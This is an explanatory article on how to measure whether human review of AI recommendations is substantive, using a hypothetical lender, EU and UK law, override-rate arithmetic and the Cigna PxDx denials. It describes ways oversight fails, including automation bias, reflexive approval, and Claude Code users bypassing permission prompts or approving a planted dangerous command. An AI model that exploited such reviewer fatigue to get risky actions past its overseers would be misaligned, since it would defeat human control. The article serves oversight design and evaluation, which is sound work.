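# How to measure whether human review of AI decisions is substantive

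## What separates substantive review from formal review

In human review of AI decisions, a person must confirm, change or reject an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. Organisations use it where a mistake could deprive someone of a loan, a job, a benefit or a correct diagnosis, and both British data protection law and the European Union's AI Act attach legal consequences to it. Its usual purpose is to catch the system's mistakes. A signature on the file shows that the step took place, but not that the person understood the recommendation, looked for faults in it or could have changed it.

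A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve or refuse each loan application. The system handles 10,000 applications a quarter and gets 400 wrong. Ten people each review about 1,000 of its recommendations, or about sixteen every working day, and the lender sends out no decision until a reviewer has confirmed or overridden the recommendation. Every file records the reviewer's name and a timestamp, so if an applicant complains, the lender can say who reviewed the application and when. But it can't say whether any decision would have been different without the reviewers.

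### The basic terms

A *reviewer* is the person who must confirm, change or reject the *recommendation*, which at the lender is a proposed decision and elsewhere may be a score, a text or a proposed action. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation, even if the recommendation was correct, as when a reviewer refuses a sound applicant the system rightly advised accepting. In *substantive review*, the reviewer is able and willing to find a faulty recommendation and change the outcome. In *formal review*, the step happens and the record is complete, but faulty recommendations go through much as they would have without it. Most real review probably lies between the two, and the same reviewer's work may be more substantive at some times than at others.

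To call a recommendation wrong, one needs something to compare it with. That is the *reference standard*, the best available judgement of what the right decision was. For an approved loan, later repayment is some evidence. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender might ask a panel of senior underwriters to decide a sample of refused files afresh. Neither method is infallible, and a mistake in the reference standard turns up in the results as a mistake by the reviewer. (The figure of 400 is a stipulation. A real lender would have to estimate it.)

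With a reference standard, the lender can calculate two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the *false-override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they override. Suppose they override 300 recommendations in a quarter, an *override rate* of 3%. If 200 of those overrides fall on wrong recommendations, the hit rate is 200/400, or 50%, and the false-override rate is 100/9,600, or about 1%. Because a loan decision has only two possible outcomes, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects an error and overriding a correct one introduces an error. The lender therefore ends the quarter with 200 + 100 = 300 wrong decisions instead of 400. If the reviewers had instead made the same number of overrides at random, about 12 would have fallen on wrong recommendations and 288 on correct ones, leaving 388 + 288 = 676 wrong decisions. The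 override rate is 3% in both cases, but the reviewers differ in *appropriate reliance*, which means following the recommendation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 experiment on this bias in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggested rating was wrong, and experienced radiologists were affected too.

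*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. If the lender's dashboard shows 100% human oversight because every file has a signature, the number is accurate as a count of signatures but has very little validity as a measure of oversight.

### Four conditions, and how each can fail alone

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identifies four things a person needs to do that: knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), power to change the outcome ("causal power"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On this account, a reviewer who lacks any one of these is ineffective, even with the other three.

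The lender can fail on any one of them while satisfying the rest. If the system misreads an applicant's weekly wage as a monthly one and recommends refusal, a reviewer who sees only the recommendation and a risk score, without the payslips, lacks the knowledge to catch the error. She is alert, wants to catch faults, and could reverse the refusal with one click, but nothing on her screen suggests that it is wrong.

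A reviewer who has the applicant's payslips may spot the mistake and click "override", but she lacks power if the refusal letter went out the night before. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-option, and they also use the term for workplaces where nobody takes the person's actions into account. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

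Self-control fails when the reviewer has the payslips and the working button but cannot keep her mind on the file. Sterz and colleagues give two examples: sleep deprivation, and a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles when nothing happens. In the second, the fault lies more in the job than in the person. Automation bias can also weaken self-control. Sterz and colleagues explain that it grows when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to direct attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can strengthen the habit. At the lender, a reviewer sees on average 24 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

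The remaining failure lies in the reviewer's intentions. The reviewer sees the misread wage and could correct it, but confirms the refusal anyway because only an override requires a written report. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can have this perverse effect on people who doubt they could justify an override. They also give the example of a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides high rankings of applicants of colour. A reviewer at the lender who discriminated in the same way would have an override rate that looks healthy.

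On their analysis, the three conditions other than intention together amount to moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs.

The scheme is useful to a measurer mainly as a list of things to examine. It is a conceptual analysis rather than a study of working reviewers, and it can be applied circularly. If a reviewer misses a fault, one can always conclude that she didn't know enough, and then the condition explains nothing. To avoid that, someone has to establish what she knew and could do separately from whether she caught the fault. A reviewer who meets all four conditions to a reasonable degree may still miss errors, so evidence about the conditions cannot replace evidence about results.

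### Rival definitions of good oversight

Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, but EDPS separates them. For EDPS, oversight is meaningful when a person in a position to monitor the system takes an active part and improves the quality of its decisions, rather than performing a formality. It is effective when the person's involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The definitions overlap, since both include better decisions, but they still offer a workable distinction between what reviewers do and what happens to applicants. To measure what reviewers do, the lender would look at what they can see, how long they have and whether they actually examine the file. It would have to compare decisions made with and without review to measure the effect on applicants.

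*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges the effectiveness of oversight solely by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system's operation. A measure based on harm has to give more weight to a family wrongly refused a mortgage than to a customer wrongly refused a slightly larger overdraft, whereas a count of wrong decisions treats the two errors as equal.

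Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm, each of which needs its own evidence. In handover, people take over where the system fails or reaches its limits, so the lender would need to know how well reviewers decide those files on their own. Error detection means finding inadequate recommendations and deciding whether to override them, and the hit rate is its natural measure. Synergy requires people to rely on the system appropriately enough that the two together do better than either alone. To show synergy, the lender would need to know the false-override rate and how well its reviewers do without seeing a recommendation.

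Their definition also divides oversight among several people. A reviewer may correct single decisions while a developer watches for patterns over weeks and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. If an analyst at the lender notices that the system keeps misreading weekly wages and has it fixed, he may prevent more harm than the ten reviewers put together. This would count as better oversight if the lender measured harm, but not if it measured only the reviewers, who might even seem to do worse afterwards if the remaining errors were harder to spot.

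On another view, review matters even where it leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Better together?*, the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three arguments for human oversight in the literature on fairness. The first, a familiar one, is that people can correct errors and bias. The second is accountability. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot answer for a decision, so a natural person should. The third is empathy, the ability to take in someone's circumstances, as when a teacher finds out why a student is failing before deciding what to do. One could also appeal to dignity, meaning an applicant's interest in having a person consider her case. To measure review in this sense, the lender would check whether reviewers can give reasons for their decisions and whether an applicant who explains an unusual income gets a hearing, since hit rates would reveal little about either.

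These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same quarter. Suppose 400 of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers correct 200 of them but replace 200 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The total number of wrong decisions is still 400, so by a count of correct decisions, review has achieved nothing. By the harm-based definition, it may have achieved a good deal if the corrected errors concerned mortgages and the new ones concern overdrafts. Someone who cares mainly about accountability would want to know whether the reviewers can explain and answer for their decisions.

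Accountability does not excuse formal review, though. If Sterz and colleagues are right about moral responsibility, a reviewer who lacks knowledge, power or self-control is not responsible for the outcome, and her name on the file only gives people someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same problem, which they call an illusion of control, where people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The argument from empathy also has to account for errors. Reviewers who override at random, as in the earlier example, add 276 wrong decisions a quarter, and anyone who defends their work on grounds of dignity should say how many wrong decisions dignity justifies.

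### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

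Sterz and colleagues compare these articles with their own conditions and find that they cover knowledge, power and self-control, but hardly anything about intentions. They also find the wording too vague to determine whether oversight is effective in a particular case, and expect that courts will have to decide. The articles are about enabling people to oversee AI, and they set no hit rate. A reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still succumb to it.

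These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 under that law, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case concerned the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2020 and 2022 (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). Uber disputes the decision and says that people are now involved. A measure of review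 would have to show whether their involvement is substantive.

In the United Kingdom, the rules that apply to a decision depend on the quality of human review. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* and fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated when people played no meaningful part in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The article does not define "meaningful", but ministers may specify by regulation which cases qualify.

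The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has filled the gap with draft guidance. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that a reviewer should do or have:

1. assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome;
2. have the ability to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
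4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The lender can still test a sample of reviews for quality, as long as every file has been reviewed. ICO also wants a record of *how* the reviewer was involved, but the lender's names and timestamps show only that someone was.

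The guidance dates from 31 March 2026 and still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* said a final text was expected in the summer. But ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is to follow. Courts will have to take it into account, and Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027.

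Under the British rule, applicants' legal protections depend on whether human review is substantive or merely formal. When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C entitles the person to information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest it. The ICO's examples of significant decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender that mistakes formal review for meaningful involvement will conclude that these safeguards do not apply and may well not provide them, leaving applicants with neither substantive review nor the protections the law requires in its absence.

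That mistake seems to be common. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, was that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" as part of the process. A sample of 30 employers who agreed to talk to a regulator can't support a national percentage, but the draft impact assessment accompanying the guidance (ICO, 2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

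### Why anyone should measure it

Green, who analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, raised an objection in 2022 that shows why oversight needs to be measured. As Sterz and colleagues summarise it, there is little evidence that people can reliably supervise AI systems. People rely too much on wrong outputs and override right ones, and remedies such as training or displayed confidence scores work inconsistently. Requiring oversight may then do harm by lending legitimacy to a faulty system. Organisations also often buy these systems to improve on human judgement, yet appoint the same humans to supervise them. Green wanted evidence that people can supervise these systems before a law makes anyone depend on that supervision.

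Sterz and colleagues reply that operators have caught automated errors in some documented cases, that research is finding out what helps them, and that it would be rash to dismiss oversight before settling what it is supposed to achieve. The reply is fair, but it leaves the burden of proof where Green put it, because errors caught by other reviewers are not evidence about the lender's own ten reviewers. The worry about legitimacy also applies to the measures. If a lender reports a flattering number for the quality of its review, it makes a faulty system look more legitimate than the signatures did, so construct validity matters as much as the number.

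Measuring the lender's review therefore means answering five questions, whether from checklists and logs or from tests. Could the reviewers find faults, given their knowledge, the information on their screens and the time they had? Did they find them, either in ordinary work or among deliberately planted errors? Did they give specific reasons for their objections, such as a misread wage, rather than just a feeling that the score looked low? Did fewer people suffer wrong decisions than would have without the review? Did anyone learn from the errors? A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. Reviewers may be able to spot a misread wage but never look at the payslip, or they may spot it and then lose the argument with a team leader. Even if they correct all 400 errors this quarter, they can expect much the same errors next quarter unless somebody tells the people who maintain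 the system what went wrong.

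## What checklists and routine records can show

The lender already has some evidence about its reviewers in job descriptions, training certificates and a log of who decided which application and when. These records are easy to examine because no reference standard is needed, but without one the lender can conclude less from them. They are better for exposing formal review than for confirming substantive review. A reviewer who never opened the payslips can't have checked the wage against them, but one who did may still have missed the error.

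### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a continuum of ways to check whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist. At the other, researchers test whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

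Three sample checklist items come directly from Article 14, and the lender could easily satisfy all of them. The first is that someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to overtrust AI. A slide in the induction course would be enough, whether or not she remembers it three months later or acts on it. The second is that she has had adequate training to understand the system's capacities and limitations. A certificate proves that she attended, but not that she could name the kinds of income the system tends to misread, and the auditor has to decide what "adequate" means. The third is a stop button. A checklist works well here because an auditor can look for the button and try it, and if there isn't one, the overseer probably can't stop the system. But a working button doesn't show that anyone would know when to press it.

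Longer checklists don't solve the problem. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that one could keep adding items forever, such as the skills an overseer needs or the maximum time she may spend on the task. They also worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if the organisation is allowed to justify it afterwards.

Empirical tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to achieve, but they are expensive. The lender would need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the study and interpret the results. Findings about personal loans might not apply to mortgages, and it is unclear how often the lender should repeat the test as the system and the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum therefore suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But under that rule,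 an organisation that ticked every box would never have to test, even though it may be the one that most needs to. It would be safer to base the testing requirement on the stakes of the decision.

Some items in regulators' checklists are more informative than these samples. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, give reviewers a manageable caseload and make them independent enough to influence senior decisions. The caseload can be checked with arithmetic. Sixteen files in an eight-hour day leave at most 30 minutes for each, which may well be enough. At 160 files a day, the limit is three minutes, which is too short even for a well-trained reviewer if the documents alone take four minutes to read.

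The EDPS also published a self-assessment checklist for EU institutions, which calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high (EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers roles, scenario-based training, reviews after failures, decision logs, audit trails and management metrics. An institution could tick the item on decision logs even if nobody had read the logs.

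### Conditions, conduct and results

In the summer of 2025, a working group at a seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, proposed a list of metrics. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, groups the metrics by level: the organisation, the oversight personnel, the AI system, the technology that supports the overseers, and the overseers' interventions. For the lender, it is more useful to sort them by what they are evidence of.

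| Evidence of | Metrics the group proposed | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Documentation; knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task; motivation; interpretability and predictive performance of the support technology | Whether reviewers know how the system treats weekly wages |
| Conduct | Efficiency; cognitive load; time to resolution; coverage of delegation; alignment with protocols | Minutes between opening a file and deciding it |
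| Results | Performance with and without oversight; effectiveness of detection and of interventions; global success indicators; costs | Wrong decisions after review, compared with 400 without it |

Some of these metrics fit in more than one row. High cognitive load, for instance, describes how reviewers are working but also helps explain why they miss things. The group gives no formulas or thresholds, so the lender would have to decide how to calculate each metric and what values should cause concern. The lender's log mostly contains evidence of conduct, and the usual mistake is to read a figure about conduct as if it were a result.

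### Override rate

The lender can read its override rate directly from the log. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* quotes the Dutch data protection authority, which called tracking rejections "a simple method" and recommended it as a starting point.

Suppose an AI makes recommendations on 10,000 applications, and 400 of the recommendations are wrong. Three teams each review all 10,000 and override 400, so each has an override rate of 4%. Team A overrides the 400 wrong recommendations. Team B picks files at random, so an average of 16 of its overrides (4%) fall on wrong recommendations and 384 on correct ones. Team C overrides 200 wrong recommendations and 200 correct ones.

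| Team | Override rate | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Hit rate | False-override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 400 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 4% | 16 | 384 | 4% | 4% | 768 |
| C | 4% | 200 | 200 | 50% | about 2% | 400 |

Team B increases the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 768, because it misses 384 errors and introduces another 384. Team C ends with 400 wrong decisions, the same number as without review.

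A formula shows why the override rate can't distinguish the teams. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-override rate, then

override rate = *e* × *H* + (1 − *e*) × *F*.

The log supplies the left-hand side. Even if the lender knows *e*, a single equation can't determine both *H* and *F*. Take any team with 400 overrides, and let *h* be the number that fall on wrong recommendations. The team misses 400 − *h* errors and introduces 400 − *h* new ones, so it leaves 800 − 2*h* wrong decisions, which could be anything from 0 to 800. (Sensitivity and criterion, two measures that separate a reviewer's ability to spot faults from her general readiness to object, need *H* and *F* as inputs, so the override rate alone won't yield them either.)

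Extreme override rates are more informative. If a team overrides only 50 recommendations, it misses at least 350 of the 400 errors, even if every override is right, and its hit rate is at most 12.5%. If a team overrides 1,000, at least 600 of those recommendations were correct. The lender then ends up with at least 600 wrong decisions instead of 400, so it would have done better without the review. But both conclusions depend on the figure of 400. If the AI system had made only 60 mistakes, 50 overrides might be close to perfect. The lender therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the system's error rate.

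Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the rate falls by half, reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or developers may have fixed half the errors. Setting a quota for overrides makes the problem worse, because the easiest way for reviewers to meet it is to do what Team B does.

### Agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. When reviewers can only approve or refuse a loan, it equals 100% minus the override rate, so all three teams score 96%. When reviewers can also alter a recommendation, for example by approving a smaller loan, the lender has to decide whether a partial change counts as agreement and should report such changes separately.

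Careful reviewers will usually agree with a good AI system, and the more accurate the system is, the less the agreement rate shows about the people reviewing it. If the system is right in 96% of cases, a flawless team would agree with it 96% of the time, and a team that confirmed everything unread would agree 100% of the time. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, those rates are 99.9% and 100%.

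Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because most commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too.

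Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so we can't attribute the whole difference to attention. The approval rate also excludes every command that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The lender would make the same omission if it calculated its agreement rate only from files that reached a reviewer, when others were decided without one.

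In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approval rate would hardly show whether a tester caught the dangerous command. In a session of 51 prompts, a tester who refused only that command would have an approval rate of 98%, compared with 100% for one who approved everything.

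These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, though they knew they were being evaluated.

Under the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, UK guidance written before the 2025 Act, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The guidance also says reviewers should be able to explain why they accepted an output as well as why they rejected one. A lender that records reasons only for overrides will have none for the other 96% of its files.

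### Review time

Review time runs from when a reviewer opens a file to when she decides it, minus interruptions. The lender's log has only one timestamp per file, so the nearest substitute is the gap between a reviewer's consecutive decisions. That gap usually overstates review time because it includes interruptions. It can also understate review time if she reads several files and then submits the decisions together, which the lender should rule out before accusing anyone of carelessness.

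Averages are a poor summary of review time. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of fifteen files and leaves the sixteenth open during an hour-long lunch has an average of nearly four minutes but a median of ten seconds. A better measure is the share of decisions that took less time than a careful colleague, when timed, needed just to read the necessary documents.

Routine records can show how little time reviewers spend on each decision, as they did at the American health insurer Cigna. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records of a Cigna system called PxDx, which flags claims where the test or treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical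 director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or around 3,000 every working day. At one minute per claim, that would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year.

Former employees said that the doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it took ten seconds to do 50. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it would not answer further questions. Plaintiffs in a California class action then made the same accusation, with the same figure of 1.2 seconds (Associated Press, 2023), though these are allegations and not findings.

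If the figures are right, no one examined these claims individually, but the figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind the system, said it was designed to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. A good list of rules might do that accurately without a doctor, but in that case the list determined the outcome and the doctor's signature was a formality.

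A low number of complaints would also have been weak evidence of careful review. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and van Terheyden won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test. The lender's count of appeals will miss mistakes that applicants don't contest, and a second reviewer who agrees with the first may have made the same mistake.

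Long review times are weak evidence of quality. A reviewer may spend 20 minutes on a file because the software is slow, or because she is looking for reasons to justify what the system recommended. Some correct decisions take only seconds, such as refusing an applicant who is under age. Staff who know that managers track review times can also easily leave a file open for longer. Cigna's managers tracked them to encourage speed, sending medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

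### Files opened

For this measure, the lender first decides which documents a reviewer needs to check a recommendation, then calculates the share of decisions for which she opened all of them before deciding. If she didn't open an applicant's payslips, she couldn't have compared them with the wage the system used, so any correct override of a misread wage was luck or came from some other clue.

The lender should calculate the share separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals, because the overall figure can hide a low share for refusals. Suppose the system recommends 7,000 approvals and 3,000 refusals, and reviewers open the payslips for 95% of the approvals but only 20% of the refusals. The overall share is 72.5% (7,250 of 10,000 cases), even though no reviewer opened the payslips for 2,400 of the people the system recommended refusing.

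The British regulator, the ICO, found a similar pattern in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers it spoke to regarded their tools as decision support, because hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though he clicked the button for each one.

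This means a single hiring round can contain substantive review for some candidates and formal review for others. The rejected candidates, who have the most to gain from a second look, don't get one. It is hard to say how often this happens because the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is based on voluntary conversations, not an audit or investigation. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. An employer that logs which files reviewers open wouldn't need to rely on either source.

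A reviewer can open a document without reading it. If the lender's software displays the payslips automatically whenever a reviewer opens an application, the share of reviews in which the payslips were opened will be 100%, whether or not reviewers read them.

### Behavioural traces of engagement

More detailed logs can record how far a reviewer scrolled, how long she stayed on each page and whether she searched for anything. The lender could calculate the share of files in which she carried out a particular check, such as opening the page that states whether a wage is weekly or monthly. The log would show which files she decided without seeing that page, but not whether she read it carefully when she did open it.

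Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, say there is currently no simple way to measure whether people are mentally engaged when they make decisions with a machine's help. Researchers can record brain activity with electrodes (EEG) or track pupil size, but both methods take considerable effort and expertise, and a lender is unlikely to use EEG to monitor ten loan officers for a quarter.

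Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a questionnaire instead. Their first draft adapts items from scales in education and healthcare. Reviewers would rate, for example, how much the system helped them compare options, or how confident they are that they understand the risks of following a recommendation. An existing 14-item questionnaire includes the statement "I checked the AI suggestions for errors", but nobody has validated it, and Fischer and Schraffenberger think it focuses too much on the recommendation and too little on the rest of the decision.

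The usual way to score such a questionnaire is to average the ratings. A low average would be worth following up, because reviewers who admit they don't compare the options probably don't. A high average is harder to trust, because someone with a strong automation bias may sincerely feel she understands every recommendation, and someone whose manager will see the answers has a reason to say she checks everything. Several of the draft items also concern what the system did for the reviewer, so a low score may point to a bad interface rather than a careless reviewer. Fischer and Schraffenberger suggest that decision-makers could also use the items as a checklist, for instance as a reminder to consider alternatives. For now that seems the safer use, since it doesn't require the scores to be accurate.

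### Which patterns justify an investigation

A pattern in the log justifies an investigation if substantive review would be unlikely to produce it. For example, reviewers might make many decisions faster than anyone could read the documents, or confirm recommended refusals without opening the evidence. Their override rate might also be far below or far above the system's estimated error rate.

The lender can also compare its reviewers with one another. If it distributes the files at random and they make 300 overrides in total, each of the ten should override about 30 of their 1,000 files. Even if all ten were equally inclined to override, their counts would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5.4, so most should lie between 19 and 41. A count of 4 or 90 deserves a closer look, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is doing a poor job. A reviewer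 with 90 overrides may be overriding at random, or may be the only one who reads the payslips.

An override rate that stays the same when it should change can also be a sign of poor review. Suppose a faulty update doubles the system's errors from 400 to 800. If reviewers still caught half of the errors and overrode about 1% of correct recommendations, they would make nearly 500 overrides, and their override rate would rise from 3% to about 5%. If it stays at 3%, they are probably missing most of the new errors. A rate that falls steadily over the working day is also suspicious, unless the difficult files all arrive in the morning.

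In each of these cases, the lender should talk to the reviewers and have senior underwriters decide a sample of the files afresh. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a batch of very simple applications.

No pattern in the records, however, can show that the review is sound. Suppose the reviewers in Team B open every document, spend 25 minutes on each file, write a paragraph of reasons and override 4% of the recommendations. They could be conscientious but mistaken about what makes a loan risky, so that their overrides are no better than chance. Every figure in their log might match Team A's, yet they would raise the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 768. The lender can't tell the two teams apart until someone establishes which recommendations were wrong, because the teams differ only in which files they override.

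## Testing reviewers' competence and their understanding of the recommendation

Tests can show whether reviewers have mistaken ideas about what makes a loan risky, which logs can't. The lender first has to decide what to test, because "competence" can mean at least four things: judging loans well, knowing the system's faults, understanding why it made a particular recommendation, and knowing how far to trust one's own judgement. An underwriter with twenty years' experience may be excellent at judging loans but not know that the system sometimes reads a weekly wage as a monthly one. A colleague who learned about this fault in training may not know why the system refused a particular applicant. Either of them may be much too sure of her own judgement.

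| Kind of competence | What the reviewer does in the test | What the lender compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Decides files without seeing a recommendation | The reference standard |
| Knowledge of how the system fails | Says where the system is unreliable | Its documentation and known errors |
| Understanding of a particular recommendation | Says what it rests on and what would change it | The system's output on altered files |
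| Knowledge of her own limits | Says how confident she is in each decision | How often she was right |

All of these tests show what a reviewer can do when she knows that someone is checking, and she may do less in her routine work. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one, since someone who can't spot a misread wage in a test is unlikely to spot one at work.

### Unaided performance

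To measure *unaided performance*, the lender takes old files that have a reference standard and that the reviewer has not seen before, removes the recommendation and the risk score, and asks her to decide each case. A random sample of 100 files would contain only about four that the system got wrong, so the lender should include more of those.

Suppose the test has 50 files that the system got wrong and 50 that it got right. The reviewer decides 30 of the first 50 correctly and 46 of the second. Her raw score is 76%, but in ordinary work the system is wrong in only 4% of files. Weighted accordingly, her accuracy is 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 92%, or about 91%, compared with 96% for the system. The 60% is the more useful figure, because it shows how many of the system's errors she is able to recognise. (With only 50 files, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.)

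A reviewer who judges cases well alone may do worse once she sees what the system recommends. A two-stage test measures this by having her decide alone, then showing her the recommendation and letting her change her decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used this design with logic questions and calculated two rates from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. The first is how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and the second is how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

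The lender's reviewer initially disagreed with the system on 34 files. She was right on 30 and the system was right on 4. Suppose she switches to the system's answer on 3 of those 4 (75%) but keeps only 12 of her 30 right answers (40%). If she changes nothing else, she overrides 12 of the 50 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 24%, although she judged 30 of those files correctly by herself. More training in underwriting probably wouldn't help her much, because she has trouble standing by her own judgement.

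In everyday work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start, the reviewer may do even worse than in the two-stage test. An experiment by Buçinca and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that measures such as making people decide first reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The two-stage test also makes the reviewer decide first, so it may reduce the over-reliance that the lender wants to measure.

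The lender also cannot infer reviewers' unaided performance from their performance with the system's help. MIT News describes a four-week study of 67 people who judged news headlines paired with images. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week they had become worse at judging new items without it.

### Knowledge of how the system fails

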